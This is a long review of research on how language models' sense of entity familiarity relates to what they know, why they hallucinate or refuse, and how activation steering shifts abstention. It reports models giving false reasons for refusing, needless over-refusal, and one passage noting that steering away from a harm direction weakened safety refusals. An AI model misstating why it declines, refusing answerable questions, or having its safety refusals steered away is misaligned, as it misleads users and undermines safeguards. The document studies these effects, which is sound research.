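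The leading models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they could not recall 25–33% of the facts. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has already stored, much as effort can help a person recall a word on the tip of their tongue.

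Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. The Wikipedia text of about 100 words may also have helped the model guess. But GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its encoded facts even on questions that followed the order of the original text, so the strict definition of knowing doesn't explain the whole gap.

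The results also show what fame does and doesn't predict. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63% | 85% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83% | 96% |

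Gemini had stored nearly as many of the obscure facts as the popular ones, but they were much harder for it to recall. Questions about less familiar subjects did fail more often, which gives some support for using familiarity to predict whether the model can answer. But refusing every question about the least-viewed pages would be far too cautious, because Gemini could recall about 60% of those facts even without thinking.

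Whether the model should refuse also depends on whether it will think before it answers, because it may be able to answer some questions only after thinking. A signal read at the end of the question may be the same in both cases, so a gate that relies on it needs a different cut-off for each. Better still, the gate could have the model think when direct recall looks doubtful and refuse only if thinking fails.

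The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. In a multiple-choice test, reversed questions were generally no harder, so the models could recognise answers that they struggled to produce. A model may be able to answer only one version of the Oasis question, even though both concern the same fact.

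Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found a similar imbalance when they asked 36 models to describe people and the things they had made. A description of a software developer usually mentioned the developer's best-known tool, but a description of the tool often left out the developer. The models may have been able to recall some of the names they left out. Still, a model could recognise a tool without being able to say who wrote it, and a familiarity signal based on the tool's name would not detect this.

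In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found more extreme cases of facts that models stored but could not produce. They gave three small open models about 1,700 questions on subjects such as spouses and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a probe to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

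If a familiarity signal were high for one of these questions, it would correctly indicate that the model had information about the subject, but the gate would still let through a wrong answer. When refusing such a question, the model could truthfully say "I can't recall that", but "that wasn't in my training data" would probably be false.

### When familiarity is a good guide

Models generally answer more accurately about entities that people read and write about more. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up to the Bielik study, tested this with 1,200 real Polish entities in ten groups, from the least to the most viewed on Wikipedia. The largest Bielik model's share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least-viewed group to 68% in the most-viewed.

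A probe's familiarity score helped to predict Bielik's errors even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the kind of entity. But the probe was much better at separating real entities from invented ones (AUROC 0.93) than at separating the real entities that Bielik mostly got right from those it mostly got wrong (0.76). The lower score is the relevant one for a gate, and it is still well above chance.

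The signal was cruder in Gemma 4 12B and the Chinese open model Qwen3 14B. The probe separated real Polish names from invented ones, but its score hardly rose with popularity. The rank correlations were 0.09 and 0.11, compared with 0.57 for Bielik, where 1 would mean that score and popularity put the names in the same order. A score that is nearly as high for an obscure footballer as for a national hero can flag an invented name, but it is a poor measure of how much the model knows. Brzezinka warns that a model may register that an entity exists without having usable facts about it.

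Researchers often use page views as a substitute for how often a name appeared in training, which they can't count. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that each of 22 models assigned to a name, averaged over the name's tokens. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 across models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Page views are therefore a reasonable stand-in for a model's familiarity with a name, but a loose one for some models.

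A probe trained to predict accuracy can do better than page views. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave older models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name. They took the activations at the end of the name, $z_e$, and trained a probe to predict the share of questions about that entity the model would get right:

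$$\hat{p}_e = \sigma(\theta \cdot z_e).$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of weights that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The training and test sets contained different entities, with about five questions per entity. The probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model, while page views correlated at 0.32 at most. The comparison is somewhat unfair to page views, because a few pages have enormous counts that distort the correlation. On a separate test with biographies, a page-view measure that reduced the effect of these counts nearly matched the probe for one model.

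The probe also appears to measure more than fame. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, scores for those entities rose and scores for others tended to fall. Scores were also lower for entities that the model hedged about more often.

This prediction is close to the best input a name-only gate could have, because it estimates $p_e$ itself. But the limit still applies. Pythia 12B, one of the models in the study, correctly answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington. Even if the probe had predicted this share exactly, answering all 12 would have produced four false answers, and refusing all 12 would have produced eight needless refusals.

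Fame can make a model's answers less accurate on average if it leads the model to say more. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared entities in three popularity groups, based on the number of Wikidata entries about each. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision, the share of its output that was correct, fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Both measures rose for DeepSeek V3.2, so the effect of popularity has to be measured separately for each model.

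Asking a model how familiar it is with a name doesn't solve the problem. Li and Shi had models choose which of two entities they recognised better. Each model's choices tracked how widely the whole panel of models recognised a name, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, but had almost no relation to the model's own record on the entities it knew. The study used the models' stated judgements, not readings of their internal activations, but it shows how easily general fame can be mistaken for self-knowledge.

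Familiarity works best for very famous people and basic facts. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on 995 of the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. The models recognised 93–99% of them and usually gave the right occupation, country and age group. These attributes are easy, with only six options for country and five for age, but users often ask about such things. When nearly every question about a person is answerable, $1-p_e$ is small, and a gate that lets the model answer whenever it recognises the name will make few errors.

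A familiarity signal may also be good enough for decisions where mistakes do little harm. Brzezinka suggests using it to send questions about unfamiliar names to a search tool before the model starts to answer. An unnecessary search wastes a little time and money, but that is usually less harmful than a needless refusal.

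## When does the signal call unknown things known, or known things unknown?

A gate can also fail because the signal marks an unknown name as known or a known name as unknown. Researchers invented the conference name "Methods in Intelligent Human", and a model that treats it as known will probably make up a date and a venue. A model that doesn't connect "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" with Pelé may refuse a question that it could answer if the question called him "Pelé". Most studies of these errors recorded only the models' replies, so they are better evidence of how often models behave as if the signal had failed than of how often it actually failed.

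### Invented names with familiar parts

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 invented names from pieces of real ones. To make technical terms, they blended words and put the result into an existing phrase. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make entity names, they joined a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and papers. They counted a reply as a false answer if it treated one of the remaining names as real.

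Across six small open models, the rate of false answers was 33.4% when the models were asked what a name meant and 16.2% when they were asked whether the thing existed. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The next table gives the share of false answers for a subset of 1,200 invented entities and includes two larger models from 2025.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
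|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, seldom accepted that an invented event was real when asked directly, but usually supplied a location when asked where it took place. The names were the same in both cases, so their apparent familiarity can't explain the difference. The second question assumes that the event happened, and the model seems to have accepted that assumption even though it could have rejected the name. A developer could reduce such errors by having the model check whether something exists before answering questions about it. This would help Gemini 2.5 Pro much less, because it accepted 29% of the names even when asked directly.

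The errors resemble those of people who saw numbers they had practised paired with a new operator and chose to retrieve an answer they had never learned. The resemblance is only suggestive so far, because Jung and Gonen did not measure any internal signal. They also built all their names from pieces of real ones, so their results can't show how much the familiar pieces contributed.

Some of the models with low rates may just be cautious. The models that most often declined to discuss invented names also tended to decline more often for common, real ones. *HalluLens* (2025), another test with invented names, found an extreme case in which Gemma models refused questions about invented medicines because they refused questions about medicines in general. It also found that Claude accepted invented names of plants and bacteria more readily than other invented names.

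A model can also decline correctly and still mislead the user. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which the model declined to answer a question about an invented name. In 23 of them, the model also made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 replies contained something false or invented. A gate that replaced the whole reply with a plain refusal would prevent these errors, but one that only encouraged the model to decline might not.

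### Look-alike and repeated names

A near copy of a famous name should be especially easy to mistake for the original. In examples from Ferrando and colleagues, the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was correctly active on both "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men". But they chose these examples to illustrate what the feature does, so we can't infer from them how often it misses a near copy.

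People often miss a wrong name that fits the topic. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. Psychologists call this a *semantic illusion*. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tried similar questions on an early version of ChatGPT, including one that called the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat. ChatGPT was told to reply "wrong" if it noticed an error, but it did so for only 13% of the questions whose wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. Its behaviour showed the same kind of error that people make, though this version is now years out of date.

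*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a question that would be difficult for a familiarity gate: in which year did the American astronaut Louis Armstrong walk on the Moon? The trumpeter Louis Armstrong is very famous, so the signal should be high and the gate should let the model answer. A reply of "1969" would give the right year for Neil Armstrong but leave the user's mistake uncorrected.

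Repetition could also cause false recognition in models, as earlier exposure does in people. If so, an unknown name will look more familiar after it has appeared several times in the prompt. If a user pastes in a match report that mentions Wilson Brown 20 times, the model might be more likely to invent his birth date.

This prediction is untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. People who mistake a name from a list for a famous one have probably forgotten where they saw it, but the match report is still in the model's prompt, so the model could work out that Brown is familiar only from the report. But people sometimes make this mistake even when they know the source, so a model may too. If the effect exists, it would produce false answers.

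### When a strong link overrides the decisive clue

A model can also recognise every name in a question correctly and still be misled by what it associates with them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a test called Scientist QA. They paired scientists with very similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled out one of the two. The model had to choose between them.

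In one example, a model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate the theory of special relativity. The last clue rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because special relativity is so strongly linked to him.

On 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have lowered its error rate. More thinking reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but slightly increased Gemini's.

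To find out whether the models lacked the facts, Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. With little thinking, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, yet chose the wrong scientist for 19% of those pairs. These cases made up 61% of its errors. In each of the eight model settings, the model got both separate questions wrong in no more than 5.5% of its errors.

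Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often training text contains each association. Let $\pi(k)$ be how often a candidate $k$ appears, and $\pi(t \mid k)$ how often a relation $t$, such as having formulated a theory, appears with that candidate. In a simplified version of their model, with $s$ marking the wrong candidate and $*$ the right one,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi(k_s)\,\pi(t_s \mid k_s)}{\pi(k_*)\,\pi(t_* \mid k_*)}.$$

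If the wrong candidate appeared twice as often as the right one, and the misleading relation was three times as common with the wrong candidate as the correct relation was with the right one, the wrong answer would be at least about six times as likely. This derivation assumes that the details of the prompt don't change the relative likelihood of the two candidates. That is a very strong assumption, because the models usually chose correctly and the decisive clue must have helped them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger evidence in the prompt can overcome the association.

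The term $\pi(k)$ is close to fame, so we might expect models to make more errors when the wrong candidate is the more famous of the two. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, and found the opposite in all eight settings. These are three of them:

| Model | Errors when the wrong candidate is more famous | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|
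| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 8.2% | 13.5% |

The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 44.6% to 57.1% of the errors, depending on the model. The models also erred less often when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1% of scientists. A simple preference for famous names therefore can't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from a link between a particular person and a particular institution, award, role or field.

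That conclusion is plausible, but they reached it by ruling out fame and did not measure the links in the training text. Fame might also both draw the model toward a candidate and help it recall the fact that rules the candidate out. If the second effect is larger, the model will make fewer errors as candidates become more famous, even though fame still draws it toward them.

Fame may also matter more when a model doesn't know the answer. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared models' wrong answers with the right ones, and suggests that a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a better-known director or someone whose name often appears alongside the film's. In Scientist QA, by contrast, the model chooses between two names and often knows the relevant facts about both.

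The closest human parallel is the Moses question, because people who answer "two" also know the fact that should have kept them from answering. The similarity in behaviour is well demonstrated for Scientist QA, but nobody has shown that the causes are the same. The models give false answers, though they had no option to refuse. A familiarity gate would probably prevent few of these errors, since both scientists may be familiar and the misleading link may make the question look even more familiar.

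### Known things under unfamiliar names

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for the same facts under different names. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader from an alternative name to the main article. Pythia 12B, an older open model, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but when asked about Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, it answered "actor". Sometimes the alternative name worked better. Pythia gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one when he was called Pepillo II.

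In a preliminary test with 14,489 pairs of questions, Pythia answered 7,106 correctly when they used the main name, but got about 40% of those wrong when they used the alternative. In the main test, all the models were fairly robust to small changes in accents, capital letters and punctuation. Aliases and abbreviations hurt performance much more, especially initialisms such as NYT for *The New York Times*. Misspellings and other common mistakes generally had an effect somewhere in between.

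Nishida and colleagues measured correct answers, so their results don't show how often an unusual name makes a model refuse. Their work still helps separate two cases that a gate might treat alike. If the model would get the question about Jack Back wrong, it should refuse, but it would be false to give the reason as "I don't know what David Guetta does". "I don't recognise the name Jack Back" would be true, and would prompt the user to try another name. If the model would have answered correctly despite a misspelling, it has no need to refuse.

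The second situation may be common with a feature as sensitive as the one in Gemma 2 2B, since models can often answer correctly despite an error as small as the extra letter in "Joordan". People do something similar when they give up on a question they could answer because it brings little to mind at first. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the evidence about the feature and about correct answers comes from different experiments.

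Rewording a question is an easy way to check whether a model really can't produce a fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "semantic illusion" more broadly than psychologists do, for any confident wrong answer to a question that the model gets right under some other wording or setting. Gemma and Llama typically answered such questions correctly under only 17% and 13% of 30 rewordings, respectively, so one more attempt will often fail even when the model can produce the fact. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten rewordings, after which their classification of errors becomes fairly stable.

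A change of script can have a similar effect. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) compared questions with a person's name in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi, and found a gap in favour of Latin. An earlier version of its data sometimes paired two different names for the same person, with the more familiar one in Latin letters, which would have exaggerated the gap. The researchers rebuilt the data and checked every item by hand. Anyone testing a familiarity signal across languages needs similar care, or they may mistake the effect of an unusual alias for an effect of the script.

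An unfamiliar form of a name can seem familiar to a model that mistakes it for something else. In *Think Before You Link* (2026), a model had to match names in several languages to the right entities. It mistook 米, which Japanese newspapers use as an abbreviation for the United States, for the surname Mi, and never searched for the country. A system that refuses only when a name seems unfamiliar might have allowed a false answer even about such a well-known country.

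### Answers in the prompt or in the name

A model doesn't need to know anything about an entity if the user supplies the answer. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rate fell to zero in six of the eight settings and was at most 3.4% in the other two. A gate based only on whether the model knew the scientists from training could still refuse these questions, which the model would now answer almost perfectly.

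Someone might paste in Wilson Brown's biography and ask when he was born. The model's activations at Brown's name in the question could reflect the biography it has just read, and the familiarity signal might rise. But if the signal mainly registers names from training, it will stay low and the gate will trigger a needless refusal. *MemoReason* (2026) creates documents in which invented names replace the real ones, and these would help test which happens. People rarely make an equivalent mistake when the answer is in front of them, so this error has no close match among the human findings.

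Inferring an answer from the name is riskier. It works for the French village of Saint-Aubin-des-Bois. The same reasoning would place the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" in Melbourne, but Jung and Gonen invented that name. The model should refuse to answer about the festival but not about the village, although it may find both names equally unfamiliar.

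## Does steering on familiarity make refusals more accurate and more honest?

To make a model guess less, a developer can push its activations towards "unfamiliar" by the same amount on every question, or use a gate that intervenes only when the familiarity reading is low. A constant push reduces false answers mainly by making the model more reluctant to answer anything, so it also causes needless refusals. A gate can be more selective. With either method, the model can be right to refuse a question but give a false reason for refusing.

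### What a constant push changes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, separates how well a reading distinguishes two kinds of question from where the threshold for refusing lies. Suppose that familiarity readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for unanswerable questions and mean 1.5 for answerable ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model refuses whenever the reading is below a threshold $c$, then

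$$\text{unanswerable refused} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{answerable refused} = \Phi(c - 1.5),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $z$. The last column assumes equal numbers of both kinds of question.

| Refuse below | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | Refusals that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 50% | 65% |

Suppose the threshold stays at 0.75, but steering lowers every reading by 0.75. A reading of 1.2 becomes 0.45, so the model refuses that question. This has the same effect as raising the threshold to 1.5. Both curves move by the same distance, so they overlap as much as before and the AUROC is still 0.86.

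Psychologists measure the distance between the curves with $d'$ ("d-prime"), which they calculate from the two refusal rates:

$$d' = z(\text{unanswerable refused}) - z(\text{answerable refused}).$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, so it converts a share back into a position on the curve. $d'$ is 1.5 in both rows of the table. Better refusals in the sense that matters here would need a higher $d'$, and subtracting a constant can't raise it.

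Moving the threshold can still help. A model that never refuses makes the right choice on only half of these questions, and steering its threshold to 0.75 would raise that to 77%. The stricter threshold cuts the share of unanswerable questions among those the model still answers from 23% to 12%, which may justify the lost answers in a service that gives drug doses.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) tested steering on questions about social stereotypes, where the right answer is sometimes "unknown". Steering switched the model's answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of the questions where that was correct, and on 20.8% of those where the context gave the answer. For questions about religion where the context gave the answer, accuracy fell from 48% to 8%. Telling the model to abstain, without steering, can have much the same effect. For questions about age, it raised "unknown" answers from 2% to 23%.

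Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested a constant push on questions about a passage in the prompt. They told Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. Their direction was the difference between the average activations for unanswerable and answerable questions. These are the average refusal rates at the two strongest settings:

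| Push | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused |
|---|---|---|
| Towards refusing | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Towards answering | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The push towards refusing did more harm than the threshold model predicts. The second row gives a $d'$ of about 1.2. If the push had only moved the threshold, models that refused 96.8% of unanswerable questions would have refused about 75% of answerable ones. They actually refused 95.2% of answerable questions, which gives a $d'$ of only about 0.2. This calculation is rough because the rates are averages over several datasets, but the models had clearly lost most of their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

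### Where the threshold model breaks down

The threshold model assumes that a push changes every reading equally and affects nothing else. In a real network, each later layer rescales the activations before using them, so a large push shrinks the natural differences between questions. The refusal experiments of Ferrando and colleagues added a vector twice as long as the original activation vector. If the two are roughly perpendicular, rescaling shrinks the differences to less than half their original size. Che and Li add that such a push may trigger computations that the feature's normal values never trigger.

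The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos, and included control questions that the models should have answered. Steering one of the models, Qwen3-VL 8B, towards refusal raised its refusal rate on the control questions from 0% to 1% under a standard prompt, but from 11% to 54% under a guided one. Something about the standard prompt evidently blocked the steering.

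Refusal may also involve more than one direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in two small models. When they told the models to refuse everything, even five directions together could not control the refusals reliably. Those refusals came from an instruction, so knowledge refusals could involve a different number of directions.

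A direction that detects a model's ignorance well can work poorly for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, one direction identified invented entities perfectly, but steering with it made the models fabricate more. Rotating it by 15 degrees towards a direction that did control refusals raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on new questions.

Steering could therefore work better or worse than moving the threshold, but there is little evidence so far that it makes models better at choosing what to refuse. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for this benefit in Qwen3.6 27B, a much larger model than Ferrando and colleagues used. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. According to Che and Li's summary, steering with one feature did not improve calibration, and removing several at once increased hallucinations.

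### Turning Gemma's refusals all the way up and down

Brzezinka's second study has the most detailed record of how refusals respond to steering on familiarity. The steering experiment used Gemma 4 12B, the only model in the study that ever refused. It used the 126 famous, obscure and invented athletes from the first Bielik study, not the second study's full set of 1,440 Polish names.

Brzezinka subtracted the average activations for obscure and invented athletes from the average for well-known ones, then added multiples of the difference to the activations at every token in one layer. At the strongest setting in the table, the added vector was about 40% as long as the activation vector, much shorter than in Ferrando and colleagues' work.

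| Athletes | No push | Towards "unfamiliar" | Towards "familiar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% refused | 100% | 0% |
| Obscure or invented | 73% refused | not given | 0% |

Without steering, Gemma refused 49 percentage points more often when the athlete was obscure or invented than when the athlete was famous. Steering it towards "familiar" erased that difference, and Gemma wrote fluent biographies of all the athletes, including the invented ones. Steering it strongly the other way made it refuse every famous athlete. Steering in either direction made Gemma less discriminating about when to refuse.

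Random directions of the same length ruined the text and never produced a refusal, so the familiarity direction has a fairly specific effect. Brzezinka cautions that the direction came from the same athletes used to test it, and that the steering continued while Gemma wrote its reply. The result shows that the direction can control refusals, but it doesn't show that the familiarity reading at the end of a question normally does so.

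Without steering, Gemma's refusals among well-known athletes were concentrated on those with lower familiarity (AUROC 0.96). Familiarity hardly predicted refusals among obscure and invented athletes, although steering along the familiarity direction still changed them. Subtracting a separate direction in a later layer, nearly perpendicular to familiarity, halved refusals of obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 36%, but adding it had no effect on refusals of famous ones. Gemma may represent familiarity in a different place from where it determines whether to refuse.

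The experiment counted refusals without checking whether Gemma could have described each athlete correctly, so some of the refusals in the original 24% may have been warranted. Raising the refusal rate to 100% surely added needless refusals, but we can't tell how many.

### Questions that differ in one phrase

A direction computed from two unrelated sets of questions may reflect differences in topic or style. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoided much of this problem by building pairs that share a template. In one set, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. In another, they paired a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out with the same question without the year, which could refer to several films. In a third, they paired harmful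 requests with harmless ones.

For each of the three reasons to refuse, they computed a direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly with the small reasoning model Qwen3 4B. They measured how often the model refused questions it should have refused (the abstention rate) and questions it should have answered (the over-abstention rate).

A helpful intervention would raise the abstention rate without raising over-abstention. In the middle layers, adding the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge raised the abstention rate for those questions, but adding a direction also raised over-abstention for all three kinds of question. Subtracting a direction lowered the abstention rate. We would expect these results if steering moved the model's threshold for abstaining.

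Directions from matched pairs had consistently stronger effects than directions from unmatched questions, and random vectors had no clear effect. The test of missing knowledge has a weakness, because it counts every question about a real entity as one the model should answer. Qwen3 4B would surely get some of those questions wrong, so its over-abstention rate must include some warranted refusals. The pairs also don't include anything like the question about LeBron James's dentist.

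The three directions overlap slightly. Their cosines, which would be 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, were as follows:

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and harm | 0.19 |
| Missing knowledge and ambiguity | 0.16 |
| Ambiguity and harm | 0.09 |

Unrelated directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so chance can't explain the overlap. The overlap is still small, since moving the activations 16 units along the harm direction moves them only about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction. But in one case, subtracting the harm direction made Qwen output a made-up actress for a film role it had just described as unfamiliar. Because the directions overlap, a developer who steers a model to refuse fewer factual questions may also weaken its safety refusals.

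### Using the signal as a gate

A direction that works poorly for steering can still work well for deciding when to refuse. Lavi and colleagues also used their direction without steering, refusing a question when its activations lay far enough along it. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a score that weighs both kinds of error averaged 84% for Llama and 82% for Gemma. On such a set, the strongest steering towards refusing would make the right choice about 51% of the time, and the strongest steering towards answering about 59%. Milder steering might do better, but the comparison shows how much information can be lost by steering every question by the same amount.

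The best cut-off varied between datasets. When Lavi and colleagues tested a direction from one dataset on another, choosing a new cut-off improved results by 3% to 24%. The direction still ranked the questions fairly well, so a developer who moves a gate to a new kind of question should at least recheck the cut-off. The questions in these tests depended on a passage in the prompt, and a gate for facts the model must recall from training could perform worse.

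Brzezinka tested gates for facts recalled from training, using 320 Polish names for each model, a quarter of them invented. A familiarity probe scored each question before the model answered, and other methods scored the answer afterwards. The table shows the error rate averaged over all 320 possible cutoffs, from answering only the best-scoring question to answering every question. The last column is calculated here from each model's overall error rate.

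| Model | No gate | Familiarity probe | Disagreement among five answers | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 84% | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 98% | 92% | 94% | 89% |
| PLLuM 12B | 92% | 85% | 81% | 72% |

These models had learned so little about the names that even a perfect gate would have a high average error. The probe achieved about half of a perfect gate's improvement for Bielik, two-thirds for Qwen and a third for PLLuM, another model adapted to Polish. The probe runs before the model writes anything, whereas comparing five answers requires generating all five. Some of the gain must come from detecting invented names, which is the easier part of the task.

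Averaged across the four models tested, every method that examined the answer beat the probe. Most of that lead came from Gemma 4 12B, and Brzezinka attributes it to the scoring, because the judge usually marked Gemma's refusals as correct. When Gemma did answer, it was wrong 90% of the time, and no gate helped much. On the other three models, the probe averaged 83%, close to the 82% for comparing five answers and better than the three remaining methods.

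#### A gate that sets the strength of the push

Gating and steering can also work together. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active when a model correctly chose "Unanswerable", and for others that were active when it correctly answered. While the model reads the prompt, their method strengthens three features of the first kind and weakens three of the second. The strength depends on a gate,

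$$g(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x) - \tau}{T}\right),$$

where $u(x)$ is the average activity of the chosen abstention features at the end of the question. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the threshold $\tau$ lies midway between the average readings for the two groups, and $T$ is a quarter of the distance between them. A typical unanswerable question therefore gets about 88% of the full push, and a typical answerable one about 12%.

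Hasanov and colleagues tested this with LLaVA 1.6 on questions about images and with Qwen3.5 2B on text. The maths row averages three sets of problems. The multi-hop questions require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs.

| Test | Answerable questions right, before → after | Unanswerable questions refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 37.5% → 31.5% | 33.2% → 50.3% |
| Maths | 71.3% → 69.2% | 71.0% → 88.2% |
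| Multi-hop | 48.3% → about 46% | 83.3% → 85.7% |

Steering did impressively well on maths, raising warranted refusals by 17 points while lowering correct answers by 2. On one of the three sets, both rates rose. The trade-off was worse on images, but still far better than telling LLaVA to refuse when unsure, which cut its correct answers to 6.1%. Steering on randomly chosen features brought almost no benefit.

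Hasanov and colleagues also tried adding a fixed bonus to the score of the "Unanswerable" option, which moves the threshold without using any internal signal. On images, a small bonus gave 31.2% correct answers and 43.3% warranted refusals, clearly worse than *Dr. No* at moderate strength. A larger bonus gave 29.4% and 53.8%, almost the same as *Dr. No* at its highest strength (29.5% and 54.4%). They did not report results with the gate switched off, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the gate.

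The method did slightly more harm than good on multi-hop questions. For example, to say which county a person was born in, the model may need one paragraph that gives the city of birth and another that gives the city's county. If the second paragraph is missing, the gap becomes apparent only when the model tries to connect the two facts. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that a signal read at the end of the prompt is read too early to detect this gap. Questions about a person's fame and questions about a chain of facts probably need different signals. *Dr. No* also does not use familiarity with names.

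### Is the stated reason true?

In these tests, a refusal counted as correct if the question called for one. LLaVA, for example, only had to choose "Unanswerable" from a list. An honest refusal also needs a true reason, and a model steered into refusing often has to give a reason in its own words.

If a developer steers a model until it outputs "I'm not familiar with Serena Williams", but the unsteered model would identify her correctly, the statement misrepresents the model's knowledge. Steering may make that knowledge temporarily inaccessible, as its effect on attention in Gemma suggests, but the statement would still mislead a user, who would reasonably conclude that the system had no information about her.

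Whether a reason is true depends on what it claims, and each claim needs its own check.

| Reply | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| "There is no such player." | Nobody of that name played the sport. |
| "I don't know who she is." | The model can't identify her when it has to answer. |
| "I know who she is but not her birth date." | It identifies her correctly but usually gets the date wrong. |
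| "I can't say because I have no real-time access." | The answer may have changed recently, and this is why the model declined. |

Steering can make false denials much more common. In Che and Li's experiment, about a third of refusals rejected a real entity or the question's premise, with or without steering, so when steering produced more refusals, it also produced more false denials.

The real-time excuse is harder to judge because it is a claim about why the model refused. It makes no sense for a birth date, but it is more plausible in an example from Itai and colleagues. Asked who edits the *Canberra Times*, Qwen declined, saying it had no real-time data. After they subtracted the missing-knowledge direction, it named an editor, apparently an invented one. Qwen's access to current information had not changed, so lack of access was not enough to make it decline. Lack of access may still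 have contributed to the original refusal, because the subtraction could have stopped Qwen from taking it into account.

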